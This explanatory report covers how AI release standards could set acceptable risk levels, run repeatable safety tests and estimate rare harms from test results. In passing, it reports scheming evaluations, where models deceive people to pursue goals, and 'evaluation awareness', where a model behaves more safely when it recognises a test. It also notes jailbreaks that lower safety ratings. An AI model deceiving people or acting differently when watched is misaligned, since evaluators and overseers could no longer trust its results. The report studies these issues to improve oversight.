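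*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the limit should be an absolute amount, not a percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Developers also have to agree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A developer that can choose among these baselines can usually find one that makes its release look harmless.

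The baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year, and a release passes if it adds no more than 50. If the first release adds 50, the baseline for the second is 1,050. After 15 such releases, there are 1,750 attacks a year, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Five companies that each release three models a year would reach that number in one year. If the limit were 5% of the current baseline instead, the number of attacks could more than double, to about 2,080. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows without anybody detecting it.

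The committee could instead compare every release with the level of risk on a fixed date. For example, it could decide that all releases after 1 January 2026 may together add no more than 100 attacks to that year's 1,000. Two releases that add 50 each would use up the allowance, and a third would fail even if it added only ten. This stops the baseline from drifting, but it rewards whoever releases first. *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget" that caps the risk from each component of an AI system. Somebody would have to divide a budget for the whole market among competitors, who would all want a larger share.

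A fixed baseline date also gets harder to use as time passes. By 2030 the number of attacks will have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, and experts would have to estimate how many there would have been without the new models. A cap on total attacks, whatever their cause, avoids that estimate, but a developer could then fail because criminals had become more active for some other reason.

Developers understandably object to both remedies. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a careful company that holds back loses customers and hardly makes the public any safer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise.

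The objection is weaker when companies apply it to models that rivals are only expected to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A consensus standard is one way to avoid this, since a company loses less by holding back if its competitors have accepted the same limit. The standard should therefore probably measure marginal risk from a fixed date, and never from what competitors are selling.

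### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

AI developers mostly use a different kind of criterion, based on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained it in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready.

The capability in the primer's main example is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy a model with this capability only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get its weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

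A rule that imposes no burden until a model reaches a threshold is attractive for a consensus standard, because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree to it.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra. The Free Press Journal reports that the company then kept a significant number of Astra- and cyber-related projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

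OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out the capability, without waiting for proof that the model had it. A standard has to specify whether safeguards are required when a capability can't be ruled out or only when it is proven. Requiring them when it can't be ruled out is safer if tests are unreliable, but it also delays models that turn out to be harmless.

Capability thresholds measure risk only indirectly. Ziosi and colleagues object that they mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who the attackers are. Capability thresholds also work poorly for some harms, since a chatbot doesn't need any advanced ability to make a lonely user dependent on it.

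An if-then commitment also leaves the acceptable level of risk undecided. In the Carnegie example, a determined person must "reliably" fail, but somebody still has to decide how often is reliable enough. If safeguards stop 99% of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed, which is surely too many for a catastrophic weapon.

### Weighing benefits against harms

The last kind of criterion permits a release if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The main argument for it is that the other criteria can reject a model that would do a great deal of good. Suppose the product that seriously harms 12,000 people a week also gets 40,000 people to a doctor in time to treat a serious illness. If the average harm is about as large as the average benefit, banning the product would leave the public worse off.

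But the 12,000 and the 40,000 are different people. If most of those harmed are teenagers in crisis and most of those helped are middle-aged adults, we can't tell from the total whether the trade is fair. The developer also profits either way, so it has a reason to overestimate the benefits.

Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that Anthropic has weighed risks against benefits in defining its deployment standards. But they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. For a catastrophe, the result of such an analysis may depend almost entirely on a probability that no test can measure.

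One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures rather than looking for the one with the best expected result. If a full release would do best in most futures but terribly in a few, while a release to vetted users would do tolerably in all of them, this method would favour the limited release. Hardly anybody has tested it on decisions about advanced AI.

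Weighing benefits against risks seems most useful for comparing releases whose risks already fall below an absolute limit. Without such a limit, a developer could justify almost any harm by finding enough people who benefit.

### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice builds on capability thresholds by requiring signatories to define measurable "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, based on what models can do. Signatories may add other measures, such as how a model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, signatories can use another criterion, but not for the four risks that they all have to assess.

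Signatories must also include a safety margin. According to the European Commission's text, the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and for people getting around the safeguards. A signatory may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

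Under the Code, each company chooses how much risk is acceptable. It must explain how its criteria keep the risk acceptable, but the Code sets no maximum for the probability of a catastrophe or the number of victims. A company has to estimate both probability and severity, though it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". Two signatories could therefore follow the same procedure and accept very different risks.

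CSET emphasises that companies must define their criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it can update the framework later if it records what changed and why. So a company can still raise its tolerance shortly before a release, but it must give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, the new version within five business days.

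In its report on each model, the company must justify accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are probably the most useful part for a consensus standard, because they give a regulator something specific to watch for after release.

### What developers have committed to

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

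| Part of the framework | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies would gain least from copying one another in the second row, which includes setting a level of acceptable risk, because none of them has a good answer. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company specified how likely such harm would have to be for it to refuse to release a model, and none of the other ten combined severity with probability either.

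The companies were much better at describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for these procedures.

No company provided proof that its security measures or its protections against misuse were enough to meet its own thresholds. The highest score for such proof on misuse protections was 25%, which six companies shared. None had set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

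Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk against competitors. Google DeepMind added a clause allowing this when it revised its framework. Anthropic stated that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, but that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, whether or not the threshold is low enough. The team made subjective judgements and used a deliberately demanding benchmark, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. These limitations don't undermine the finding about proof, since any company could refute it by pointing to a passage in its framework.

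Some of the frameworks have changed since the assessment. Anthropic was scored on the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 it released a new version that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks during the assessment without clear justification.

OpenAI has begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework and has added other documents, as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally. In November OpenAI announced that it now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These changes address the missing proof more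 directly than the 2025 framework did. But the announcement doesn't specify a tolerable rate of harm, and OpenAI still judges for itself whether the protections are "sufficient".

### Who should choose the level

Experts can't settle by themselves how much risk a teenager should bear so that other people get a better assistant and a company gets more revenue. They can help by estimating, for example, that a product harms 12,000 people a week, with a range for that number, and that a filter would halve it while blocking three million harmless requests.

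The question of how large a risk is overlaps with the question of how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the best estimate is 12,000 people but the true number could be as high as 30,000. Whether to compare the limit with the best estimate or the upper end depends on how cautious one wants to be, which is partly a matter of values. Experts should therefore publish the whole range and leave that choice to whoever sets the limit.

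The public is one candidate for setting the acceptable level of risk. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could hear from experts, users and people whom chatbots have harmed, and choose between concrete options, such as the model with or without the filter. This would give the people who bear the risk a say. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input, including panels of several interested groups. Stelling and colleagues gave almost all the companies they assessed 0% for seeking outside guidance, including from the public, on how much risk to tolerate.

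A hundred citizens can't easily represent 1.2 billion users, though, and a panel in Berlin has no mandate to accept risks for people in Lagos. Nobody can vote the panel out if it chooses badly, and its answer may depend on who wrote the options it was given.

Voters can remove elected authorities, which is the best argument for letting those authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. Elected authorities can also compel a company that refuses to cooperate, compensate victims, and weigh AI against the other risks they regulate. Governments already decide how much risk the public should bear from planes and power stations. But legislatures are slow, companies lobby them, and a government that wants its own AI industry to win may accept risks that fall mostly on foreigners. The EU could have set a level in its Code of Practice, but it left that to the companies.

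The arguments for letting developers set their own risk limits mostly support letting them choose the safeguards, and only weakly support letting a company decide how much harm strangers should accept from a product it sells. Developers can argue that they know their models best and can change a limit within days when a new risk appears. Nobody yet knows which limits work, so it may also help to have several companies try different ones. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility may suit a field this young, and cite an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment.

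Elected authorities seem the best choice to set the maximum acceptable risk of severe and irreversible harms, preferably after consulting a citizens' panel. Developers should be free to set stricter limits. Until a government acts, a standards committee could publish a provisional limit for each harm, name the people who chose it and give their reasons. Some countries would reject these limits, but they would have specific figures to debate.

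## Writing tests that different evaluators can repeat

A limit on harm constrains developers only if different evaluators who test the same model get roughly the same result. For example, a standard might allow a chatbot 1 unsafe reply in 1,000 when people talk to it about harming themselves. If the developer measures 0.9 in 1,000 and an outside evaluator measures 5.9, the developer will want to release the model and the evaluator will object, even though the gap may come entirely from differences in how they tested it.

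### One criterion, from claim to test

Evaluators must first define an unsafe reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. AILuminate's rule is narrower and passes refusals. Suppose 1,000 users in crisis write to a model, which encourages 4 of them to harm themselves and refuses to talk to another 150. AILuminate's rule gives a failure rate of 0.4%. According to Ryan, Anthropic also counts such refusals as failures, which would raise the rate to 15.4%.

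NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance the International Network of government testing bodies published in July, tells evaluators to state what their definition leaves out and measure its components separately. For self-harm, this could mean separate rates for giving dangerous information, encouraging the act, and failing to direct someone to help. Evaluators also need to know how often the model refuses harmless questions, such as those from a student writing about suicide prevention.

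Test writers then state what kind of user they assume. AILuminate assumes a "naive or moderately knowledgeable user with malicious or vulnerable intent", according to MLCommons. But some people ask once, while others reword a refused request until something works. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators make clear which situation a result describes. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has nearly a 10% chance of getting an unsafe reply. The real chance may well be higher, since people learn from each refusal.

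Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts write the prompts together. Clinicians, for example, know that people in crisis often talk in hints, and they can judge what a good answer would be. The prompts should include long conversations as well as single questions because, in Anthropic's words, "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

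Long conversations are harder to repeat. If the user's messages are scripted, every evaluator sends the same ones, but the fourth message may make no sense after the model's third reply. If another model plays the user, the conversation flows naturally but comes out differently each time. A standard could use scripts to compare models, and use simulated users to look for failures that the scripts miss.

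Evaluators must also fix and record the settings: the model version, the system prompt, the provider serving the model, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. NAAIMES warns that output can vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider batches requests, and that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It recommends running each prompt several times and recording whether the safeguards were on. For a public chatbot, evaluators should do the main run with safeguards on and a second run with them off.

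A clumsy prompt can make a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators adjust prompts and settings to draw out what it can do. In a self-harm test meant to cover persistent users, they look for wordings that get past the model's training. NAAIMES suggests experimenting on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final result. It counts tuning and reporting on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes.

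That split suits tests of ability better than tests for rare harms. It leaves 400 to 600 of 2,000 prompts for the final run. With 500 prompts, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of showing no failures. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and for a self-harm test it would be better to tune on a few hundred prompts and keep the rest for the final run.

Few evaluators can pay clinicians to read every reply, so they usually have a language model judge the replies instead. NAAIMES and Anthropic both want evaluators to validate such a judge against human judgments. Even a good judge can greatly overestimate the rate of a rare harm. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe ones. If 1 in 1,000 replies is unsafe, the judge will flag about 5.9 in 1,000, and about 85% of those flags will be false alarms.

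This could explain the disagreement between the developer and the outside evaluator. Both may have used the same judge on the same replies, but the developer had clinicians read the flagged ones and discard the false alarms, which left 0.9 in 1,000. Both would still miss a tenth of the unsafe replies. Checking a representative sample, as the Network recommends, wouldn't reveal these misses, because 200 random replies would probably contain no unsafe ones. The clinicians also need to test the judge on a set of replies they know to be unsafe.

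A test report should include a range as well as a score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival's score of 87 may therefore not show that it is better. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, describes a more elaborate approach in its document AI 800-3. The approach uses generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical models that can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST demonstrated them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and found that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

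Evaluators should keep full logs of the replies and the judge's verdicts, read the failures, and sort them by type. Some failures will come from the test itself, such as a misread instruction or a badly configured copy of the model. ISED recommends openness by default but would withhold prompts that teach people to get around safeguards. Evaluators can tell the public how they built a dataset of such prompts and share the details only with the developer or a trusted government body.

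### What the government institutes have agreed

The Network's members come from nine countries and the European Union. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of shared practices in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus". UK AISI lists eight areas:

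- Evaluators decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They choose between testing a model at its best and testing it as people are expected to use it, and set it up accordingly.
- They check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They describe each evaluation separately.
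- They make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They estimate uncertainty and design tests with real use in mind.
- They consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

Evaluators are unlikely to object to any of these, and panelists in the Delphi study of evaluation practices agreed on similar points. None of the eight concerns what result is good enough.

The members left five questions open. One is whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. For self-harm, the risk model would connect an unsafe reply to a person acting on it. Without one, "1 in 1,000" describes little more than how a model responds to a set of prompts. The members had also not settled what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole systems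 instead of models. Leaving that last question open is a problem for a release standard because the public uses whole systems.

When the Network met again in Seoul in July, it had completed its guidance, and individual members had written about some of these questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of their posts. Canada's institute argues for openness with exceptions, and Singapore's discusses testing whole systems in realistic environments. France's advises evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a result will inform, then start with lightweight tests. Each post comes from a single institute, so the questions remain open for the Network as a whole.

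Besides red-teaming, agents and the interpretation of results, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists two other topics the guidance leaves out: how to build new evaluations, and propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. A good self-harm test needs both, because someone has to write the prompts and the test measures a tendency. It also needs red-teaming, which includes trying persistent rewordings. Evaluators can use the guidance's advice on settings, judges and logs, but the institutes haven't yet agreed on how to test for this harm, one of the most ordinary a chatbot can do. Their next round of work will pay particular attention to agents.

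The guidance builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open to comment until 31 March. The Network's July guidance still cited the initial public draft, so NIST had probably not finished the document by then.

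Researchers at Princeton University objected in a comment on the draft that it concentrates on what models can do, and they urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. In the self-harm test, for example, a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts has a failure rate of 0.1%. A model that always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 999 has the same rate. The developer can probably fix the second model within days, but until then everyone who sends that prompt gets an unsafe reply. Evaluators can distinguish the two models only if they repeat each prompt and publish the results for each one.

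NIST has also drafted *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that an organisation can use to assemble an assessment tailored to its own purposes. That makes sense for a hospital with one use in mind, but for public release it would leave every developer with a different test, and nobody could compare the results.

### AILuminate as a working standard

AILuminate is probably the closest thing to a common safety test for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group at MLCommons developed it. Anyone could join the group, though most members were researchers and engineers. The group made design decisions by consensus and wrote a document that defines the 12 hazards and explains how to judge replies to each.

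In mid-2026, MLCommons was still offering v1.0 of its benchmark. According to MLCommons, each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Developers can use the public prompts to find weaknesses before MLCommons grades their model on the private ones. The English and French versions are official, but on its website MLCommons still labelled the Chinese version v0.5.

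Several specialised language models together score the replies, and people rate a small percentage of the replies to check those scores. The system then gets an overall grade and one for each hazard. The grades mostly compare it with a reference, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes as the best-performing public open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the reference gives violating replies to 2% of prompts.

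| Grade | Rule | Violating replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of replies | Under 1 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | Under 10 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 10 to 30 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 30 to 60 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 60 |

Only the top grade sets an absolute limit. The others depend on how safe some small open models are, so a chatbot's grade could rise or fall without any change to the chatbot. If MLCommons adopted safer reference models, for example, a chatbot graded "Good" could drop to "Fair".

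In results shown in September 2025, MLCommons rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9b "Very Good" and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro "Good". Gemma is small enough to be under the size limit for reference models, so a bigger or more famous model isn't necessarily safer on this test. All these models are now old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested when evaluators used jailbreak prompts. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, and a release panel would need to see results from both benchmarks.

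A good grade doesn't establish that a model is safe for everyone, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". An overall grade can hide a bad result for one hazard. If the 12,000 hidden prompts were divided equally among the hazards, a model could fail on 60 of the 1,000 self-harm prompts and none of the others. Its overall failure rate would be 0.5%, which is "Very Good" in the table above, even though it gave unsafe replies to 6% of the self-harm prompts. The separate hazard grades are meant to reveal such failures, but people have to check them.

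The prompts also don't represent how the public uses these models. They are mostly attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so 0.5% of prompts doesn't correspond to 0.5% of conversations, and the grade doesn't reflect how a model handles languages or kinds of user that the prompts leave out. Many of the listed results are for models reached through an API, the interface that software developers use, and these may lack the consumer app's filters. The benchmark also tests only single exchanges, so a model could get a top grade and still comply with a harmful request on the fifth message.

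### How repeatability fails

Two laboratories could apply the same policy and still disagree if they word it differently, because a judge model is sensitive to phrasing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with four small judge models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether each was safe under a written policy. The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, by restructuring sentences, swapping in synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each version meant the same as the original.

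A judge's verdicts can vary even on identical prompts, so the team also ran identical prompts three times and subtracted that background variation. Rewording still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four models. For comparison, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The verdicts therefore depend on what the policy says, but also on differences that shouldn't matter.

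Some of the flips are excusable because the cases were ambiguous, but 18% to 43% of all flips happened on clear cases under rewordings that preserved the meaning. The team deliberately made half of its main sample ambiguous, whereas only about a tenth of the cases in that benchmark are ambiguous. An ordinary mix would probably produce fewer flips, but with a larger share of them on clear cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, flipped no more often under rewording than it did from background variation alone, but 31% of its flips were still unreasonable.

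The study looked at agents, so chatbot replies about self-harm may be easier or harder to judge. Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the overall rate nearly unchanged. But with a limit of 1 in 1,000, a net change of two or three verdicts in 1,000 is enough to turn a pass into a fail. Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" with each benchmark to disclose how stable the judge is and how the evaluators configured it. A standard should probably go further and specify the judge's version and exact instructions. Evaluators would then get the same verdicts but also share the judge's mistakes, so people would still need to check it.

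Publishing a test creates a different problem, because its questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer elsewhere. ISED adds that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones and train on those. A test can also become less reliable even if its questions stay private. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again. If they use the same prompts every time, they will gradually fix the model's behaviour on those prompts, but similar prompts may still cause problems.

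Laboratories also choose different tests and settings. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. On evaluations of scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal, OpenAI found the lowest rates for its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Anthropic's Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off. Each model did especially well or badly on particular subsets of the tests. Two laboratories could therefore rank the same models differently if they used different mixes of subsets or different reasoning settings.

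This comparison doesn't show how far two laboratories would differ if they ran the same test on the same model. A joint exercise could find out by having each laboratory score the other's transcripts as well as its own. In this invented example, the numbers are unsafe replies per 1,000:

| | Scored by A's judge | Scored by B's judge |
|---|---|---|
| A's transcripts | 10 | 14 |
| B's transcripts | 25 | 35 |

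Laboratory A would have published 10 and laboratory B 35. The table shows that B's judge is 1.4 times as strict, and that B's prompts or settings produce 2.5 times as many unsafe replies. The laboratories could then concentrate on the prompts and settings, which account for most of the difference. Exchanging transcripts takes little work compared with running the tests, so a standard could require it whenever two results fall on opposite sides of the limit.

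A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with, because the results may repeat perfectly and still be wrong. If a self-harm prompt sounds artificial, a model might respond with unusual care in every laboratory that uses it. NAAIMES wants evaluators to report when a model mentions that it is being tested, but notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

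Evaluators could check whether a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test by sending each request twice, once as a tidy test question and once with typos in the middle of a rambling conversation about something else. A higher rate of unsafe replies to the messy version would be a warning, although the clutter might have confused the model. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, makes a test harder to recognize because the prompts came from users.

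Running these tests can be risky too, particularly with the safeguards off. According to Ryan, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that need a connection. Removing internet access also stops a model from looking up the answers. But if the public product can search the web, evaluators who test it offline are testing a slightly different product.

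### Public tests or secret ones

Fixed public tests are useful because anyone can repeat them and find their mistakes. If a prompt's scoring notes wrongly treat a sensible reply to someone in crisis as unsafe, a clinician who saw the notes could point this out. In a secret test, the same mistake might penalise careful models for years. Public tests are also cheap for small developers, and a test that never changes makes it easy to compare this year's models with last year's.

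A public test, however, lets developers prepare for its questions, and a company under pressure to release has a strong incentive to do so. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces this risk, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. AILuminate withholds half. In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it starts with models that interpret images and text.

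Hidden prompts also help expose a model that was trained on the public practice prompts. If it gives unsafe replies to 2 in 1,000 practice prompts and 11 in 1,000 hidden ones, it has probably learned the practice set. The hidden prompts might instead be harder, so evaluators should also run both sets on a model trained before the practice set came out.

Hidden prompts are hard to keep secret, however. When evaluators test a closed model, they normally send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the company could record them. The developer can promise not to, but a cautious committee would also replace some of the prompts after each round.

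Replacing prompts makes comparisons over time harder. Say last year's model gave 20 unsafe replies per 1,000 on last year's prompts, and its successor gives 24 on this year's. The successor looks worse, but if last year's model gives 30 on the new prompts, then the new prompts are harder and the successor is safer. Evaluators can find this out only if they can still run the old model. One advantage of using open-weight models as a reference is that a developer can't withdraw them.

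For a release decision, secret and changing prompts seem better, provided that everything else is public: the definition of an unsafe reply, the judge and its instructions, and a practice set. The committee could also publish most retired prompts, except those that would help people get around safeguards. Outsiders would then still find bad prompts, though a year late.

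## Estimating harm among the public from test results

If a chatbot answers all 12,000 of AILuminate's hidden English prompts safely, and every evaluator who repeats the test gets the same result, a committee still has to estimate how much harm the chatbot would cause among 1.2 billion weekly users. A harm that occurs in 3 of every million conversations would probably never appear in the test, but it would happen 3,600 times a week if each user had one relevant conversation a week.

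### What a clean test can rule out

If the true harm rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all turn out clean is $(1-r)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. This leaves a 95% upper bound of

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 12,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 4,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of, say, 1 in 5,000. The last column of this table assumes 1.2 billion relevant conversations a week.

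| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful conversations a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.3 million | 1 in 430,000 | 2,800 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 120 |

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a sample about the size of the one in the third row. They also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at or above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, their detection threshold. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 36,000 times in 1.2 billion weekly conversations.

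One harmful reply in 12,000 trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 2,500. With one failure, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 47 million trials instead of 30 million. If the developer then retrains the model to fix that failure, the earlier trials were run on a different model, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 12,000 prompts are really 300 questions in 40 wordings each. If all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. In practice, they don't always succeed or fail together. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested model.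 For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25. A rewording therefore adds more information than an exact repeat, but less than a new question.

The trials also need the same mix of uses as the public's conversations, because the overall rate is an average weighted by each use's share. Prompts that testers chose for their difficulty don't have that mix, and they can be poor at predicting even whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues studied misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Tests built from previously troublesome prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations predicted it 92%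 of the time for the same categories.

Finally, the estimate depends on scoring the replies correctly. A judge that misses a random tenth of harmful replies raises the bound for 12,000 trials only slightly, to about 1 in 3,600. A judge that never recognises one kind of harm, such as encouragement in local slang, is much worse, because no number of trials will reveal that harm. False alarms also matter in very large tests. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, 30 million trials of a perfectly safe model would produce 150,000 flagged replies for people to read.

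### Getting more from fewer trials

Few evaluators can collect 30 million realistic conversations. Concentrating a smaller number of trials on risky prompts lowers the bound on the overall harm rate only if there is separate evidence that the ordinary ones are safe. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and an evaluator runs 10,000 of 12,000 trials on them and the other 2,000 on everything else. If every trial is clean, the risky conversations have a harm rate of at most 3 in 10,000, so they add at most 3 in a million to the overall rate. But with only 2,000 trials on the other 99%, the overall rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670. A clean random sample of 12,000 conversations would have lowered that bound to 1 in 4,000.

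Concentration works much better for measuring how often a known kind of failure happens. The standard technique is importance sampling, in which researchers make the failure artificially common and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues apply it to replies rather than prompts. For a question $c$, they draw $k$ replies $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ from an unsafe version of the model, $q$. A judge marks each reply as harmful ($h = 1$) or not ($h = 0$). They then weight each reply by how likely the original model $p$ was to write it, compared with the unsafe version:

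$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c)$$

If the unsafe version of a model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful reply, each harmful reply it writes counts as 1/2,000 of one from the original. If 200 of the unsafe version's 1,000 replies are harmful, the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is therefore 1 in 10,000.

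The team built the unsafe version by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal calculations to make harmful replies more likely. To keep this version similar to the original, they also blended the two or switched back to the original partway through a reply. If the two versions differ too much, a few replies with huge weights can dominate the estimate.

The results matched those of brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Five hundred replies per question were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

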